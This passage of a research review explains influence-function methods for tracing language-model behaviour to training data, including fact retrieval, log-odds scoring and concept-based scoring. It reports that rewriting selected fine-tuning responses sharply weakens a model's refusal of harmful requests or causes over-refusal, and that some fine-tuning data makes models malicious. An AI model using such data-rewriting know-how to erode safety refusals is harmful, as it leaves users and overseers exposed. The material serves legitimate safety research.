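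In the main task, the model was fine-tuned on documents about 50 made-up functions. Each function returns one made-up token whatever its input, so the model can learn that token only from the documents about that function. The queries use numbers and wording that don't appear in those documents.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per function, N, from 1 to 50. They measured recall, defined as the share of a function's N documents that appear among the N highest-ranked. A random ranking would score 0.02.

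| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

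TRAK's drop from 0.88 to 0.07 is largely a result of compression, because the version with larger projections still reaches 0.51. Some of the decline could also come from the number of passes through the data, which changed along with the number of documents. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, which meant 200 passes with one document per function but only 4 with 50.

Yu and colleagues then added distractors, single lines with the same wording and answer as a query but about a different function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero, and EK-FAC's was between 0.01 and 0.18. BM25's recall stayed at 0.89 or above because each function has a unique name.

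In another task, a model was trained on rules for sending objects to one of two queues based on a single property, such as whether a suitcase has a red strap. EK-FAC was the best gradient-based method, with an average recall of only 0.19. BM25 again scored 1.00, because each rule has its own set of property words. Real documents often lack such distinctive words, so keyword search may not work as well on them.

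### Confident tokens and diluted scores

Yu and colleagues split each document's score into contributions from its tokens to find out why the gradient-based methods failed. The useful evidence was in a few tokens, and the standard score hid it in two ways.

The usual training loss for a token, called cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). Differentiating both with respect to p gives −1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)), so

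cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

A token with a probability of 0.99 keeps only 1% of its log-odds gradient, while a token with a probability of 0.5 keeps half. Once the model has learned a fact, it tends to assign high probability to the answer in the documents that state the fact, so the tokens that taught the fact contribute very little to the score.

The standard score also averages over the whole document, which is about 240 tokens long in the function task, so a few relevant tokens can easily have little effect on the score.

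Suppose two documents each have 100 tokens. In the one that states the fact, the answer token has a log-odds contribution of 10 and a probability of 0.99, and the other 99 tokens contribute 0.1 each on average. In the document without the fact, the tokens contribute 0.3 each on average. Every token except the answer token has a probability of 0.5, and the largest contribution from any of these tokens is 2 in each document.

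| Score | Document with the fact | Document without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average of all tokens | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Log-odds, average of all tokens | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cross-entropy, highest token only | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds, highest token only | 10 | 2 |

The right document ranks first only when the score combines both changes, using only the ten highest tokens and using log-odds. Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the gradient dot product on a model trained on distractors and 50 documents per function. Recall was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with only the ten highest tokens, 0.35 with log-odds, and 1.00 with both changes. Averaged over all the tasks, the two changes together raised recall for each of six methods, with gains ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the dot product.

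These results show that influence scores can fail for reasons other than a poor Hessian approximation. The dot product uses no Hessian, yet with both changes its average recall on the function task was at least 0.99, with or without distractors. Yu and colleagues kept EK-FAC's curvature estimate the same when they changed the loss, so its improvement did not come from a better inverse. The Hessian may still help on harder problems. On the queue rules, EK-FAC averaged a recall of 0.55 with both changes, compared with 0.31 for the dot product.

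Document length explains much of the failure with distractors, which have only about 12 tokens, so averaging gives each of their tokens far more weight than a token in a longer document. When Yu and colleagues added up the log-odds contributions of all the tokens, average recall with distractors was 0.85 for the dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC. Selecting the top tokens is therefore not always necessary, and it requires choosing how many to keep. The best number was larger for the queue rules than for the functions.

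Unlike the classical formula, a score based on log-odds can still credit an essential example that the model now fits perfectly, because the log-odds gradient doesn't vanish. This is useful for tracing a fact to its source, but the score no longer estimates the effect of slightly changing the example's weight in the finished model.

The switch would probably also make label errors harder to find, because it removes the factor 1 − p, which made the wrong label's score 361 times as large in the earlier example.

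Yu and colleagues also tested the log-odds change by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring how far its factual accuracy fell. They used FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark for tracing facts to training documents. When they removed the largest number of documents, log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using log-odds and selecting the top tokens together increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the dot product. Selecting the top tokens made little difference in this test, changing the drop by at most six points in either direction.

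In the removal test, the dot product caused only half as large a fall in accuracy as EK-FAC, although the two had matched in recall on the invented functions. This suggests that the Hessian matters a good deal, though the recall results alone could make it seem unnecessary.

### Influence without stating the fact

Defenders of influence functions can reply that retrieval tests measure the wrong thing. A document may help a model answer a question without containing the answer, for example by teaching it about one of the entities or how people express the relation.

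The sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues retrieved fit this description. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Others expressed the same relation for a different entity, such as "capital of" with Germany when the query was about France. In the grammar tests, most retrieved sentences that lacked the full construction contained a related one. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

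Removing the target sentences provides some evidence that indirect support matters. The full Wikipedia model got 659 of the 3,221 facts with at least ten target sentences right. The model trained without the target sentences for those 659 facts still got 398 of them right. Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences that mentioned just one of the entities, unless that entity was very common. But the test was multiple choice, so a model could sometimes pick the right answer because that answer was common, and the filter could miss sentences that used an unusual name.

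The remaining 261 facts were the queries for the retrieval test. The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong, so the net loss was 103. The filtered model may therefore have gotten many of the 261 wrong for reasons other than the loss of direct evidence, such as the different order of the training data. For those facts, the target sentences might not be the most influential ones, and a low retrieval score would not mean the estimator had failed.

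Some of the apparent indirect support is probably an artefact. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

The defence is weaker for invented facts, because the model can't learn a function's value from any other document. Still, a distractor has the same wording and answer as the query, so training on it could make the model more likely to give that answer after those words. A high rank for the distractor could therefore accurately reflect its influence, even though it is not the source of the fact.

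A direct test would be to remove the high-scoring documents that don't state the fact, retrain, and check whether the model still produces it. Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed the sentences that mention both entities, rather than the ones K-FAC ranked highest. Their results make the defence plausible but don't establish that the retrieved sentences caused the model's answers.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

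Finding influential examples is often only the first step towards changing a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using the same influence scores. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such questions. They then took 2.5% of the data from either the most helpful or the most harmful end of the ranking and retrained with one of three changes:

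- **Deletion:** they left the examples out.
- **Upweighting:** they doubled the examples' weight in the loss.
- **Rewriting:** they kept each prompt but replaced its response with one that declines to answer or, in a separate run, one that encourages answering.

Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deletion and upweighting. These effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a clear pattern either. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after rewriting towards abstention.

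| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The ranking clearly identified better examples to rewrite than random selection did, but the models also became less precise about when to refuse. For OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% when the most harmful examples were given new responses.

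Rewriting responses tests whether the ranking finds prompts that are relevant to the behaviour. It doesn't test the influence function's own prediction, because a new response gives the example a new gradient. Both ends of the ranking contained more prompts related to unanswerable questions than the rest of the data. Ranking by the absolute size of the score also worked about as well as using its sign, so for this purpose the size of a score seems to matter more than its sign.

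The choice of estimator still mattered. On OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC influence functions produced larger lasting changes than TRAK, gradient similarity or selecting the examples with the highest loss. Luo and colleagues also tried selecting the prompts that appeared most strongly unanswerable based on the model's internal activity. This was less effective at increasing abstention, probably because many of those examples already had responses that declined to answer.

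A test on harmful requests gave similar results. OLMo2-7B's safety score on the HarmBench requests was 0.841 with the original data. Upweighting the examples that should strengthen refusal lowered it to 0.816, while upweighting those that should weaken refusal raised it to 0.863. Both effects were small and in the wrong direction. Rewriting the helpful examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it only to 0.631. Rewriting the helpful examples to encourage refusal made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Its score on XSTest, which measures this problem, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

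The weak results for deletion contrast with the FTRACE-TREX experiment, where removing documents substantially lowered accuracy. One likely reason is that a specific fact often depends on relatively few documents. A general habit such as declining to answer may come from many fine-tuning examples and from earlier training, so the model can keep it after losing 2.5% of the fine-tuning data.

### Scoring data against a concept

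Using a single response as the query can also favour training examples that share its wording or incidental details. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the query's loss with a measure of a general trait, such as malice or flattery. They represented the trait by a direction v in the model's activations, which are the numbers that a layer passes to the next one. If a(q) is the list of activations for a query q, the strength of the trait is v · a(q), and the influence of a training example z is, apart from its sign,

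∇[v · a(q)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

where both gradients are with respect to the parameters. This takes as long as an ordinary influence function, but it leads to two much faster approximations. The first, projection difference, leaves out the Hessian and the dependence of the activations on the parameters. For a prompt x with training response y, it gives

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y′ is the response that the model would have written itself. A vector filter also drops the second term, which leaves v · a(x, y). It is faster because the model doesn't have to write a response, but it can overestimate the effect of an example that the model already resembles. If the training response has a trait strength of 5.0 and the model's own response has 4.8, the vector filter gives 5.0, while the projection difference gives only 0.2.

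The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples. The times for the two gradient-based methods exclude the time spent approximating the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four fine-tuning data sets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or mathematical mistakes. Training on such data can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations too. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how malicious the responses were from 0 to 100.

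Concept Influence separated the harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four data sets. The faster methods also beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the training examples resembled the behaviour being tested. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient-based methods. A wrong calculation doesn't look malicious, so a method that only measures malice in the text can easily miss how that example affects the model.

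Removing data worked better here than in the abstention experiments, probably because most of the malice came from the fine-tuning data. A small part of that data could have a large effect. With insecure code, training on the full mixture gave a malice score of about 1, while training on only the highest-ranked examples gave one roughly ten times as high.

Kowal and colleagues also applied the methods to OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of its English data raised Qwen2-7B's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and a malice score of 0.8. This reduction in malice is small on a scale of 100, and some of it may come from using less data, since malice generally increased with the amount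 of training data.

A developer can also use the two faster methods to screen data before fine-tuning, because they need only the original model, while an ordinary influence function needs the fine-tuned one.
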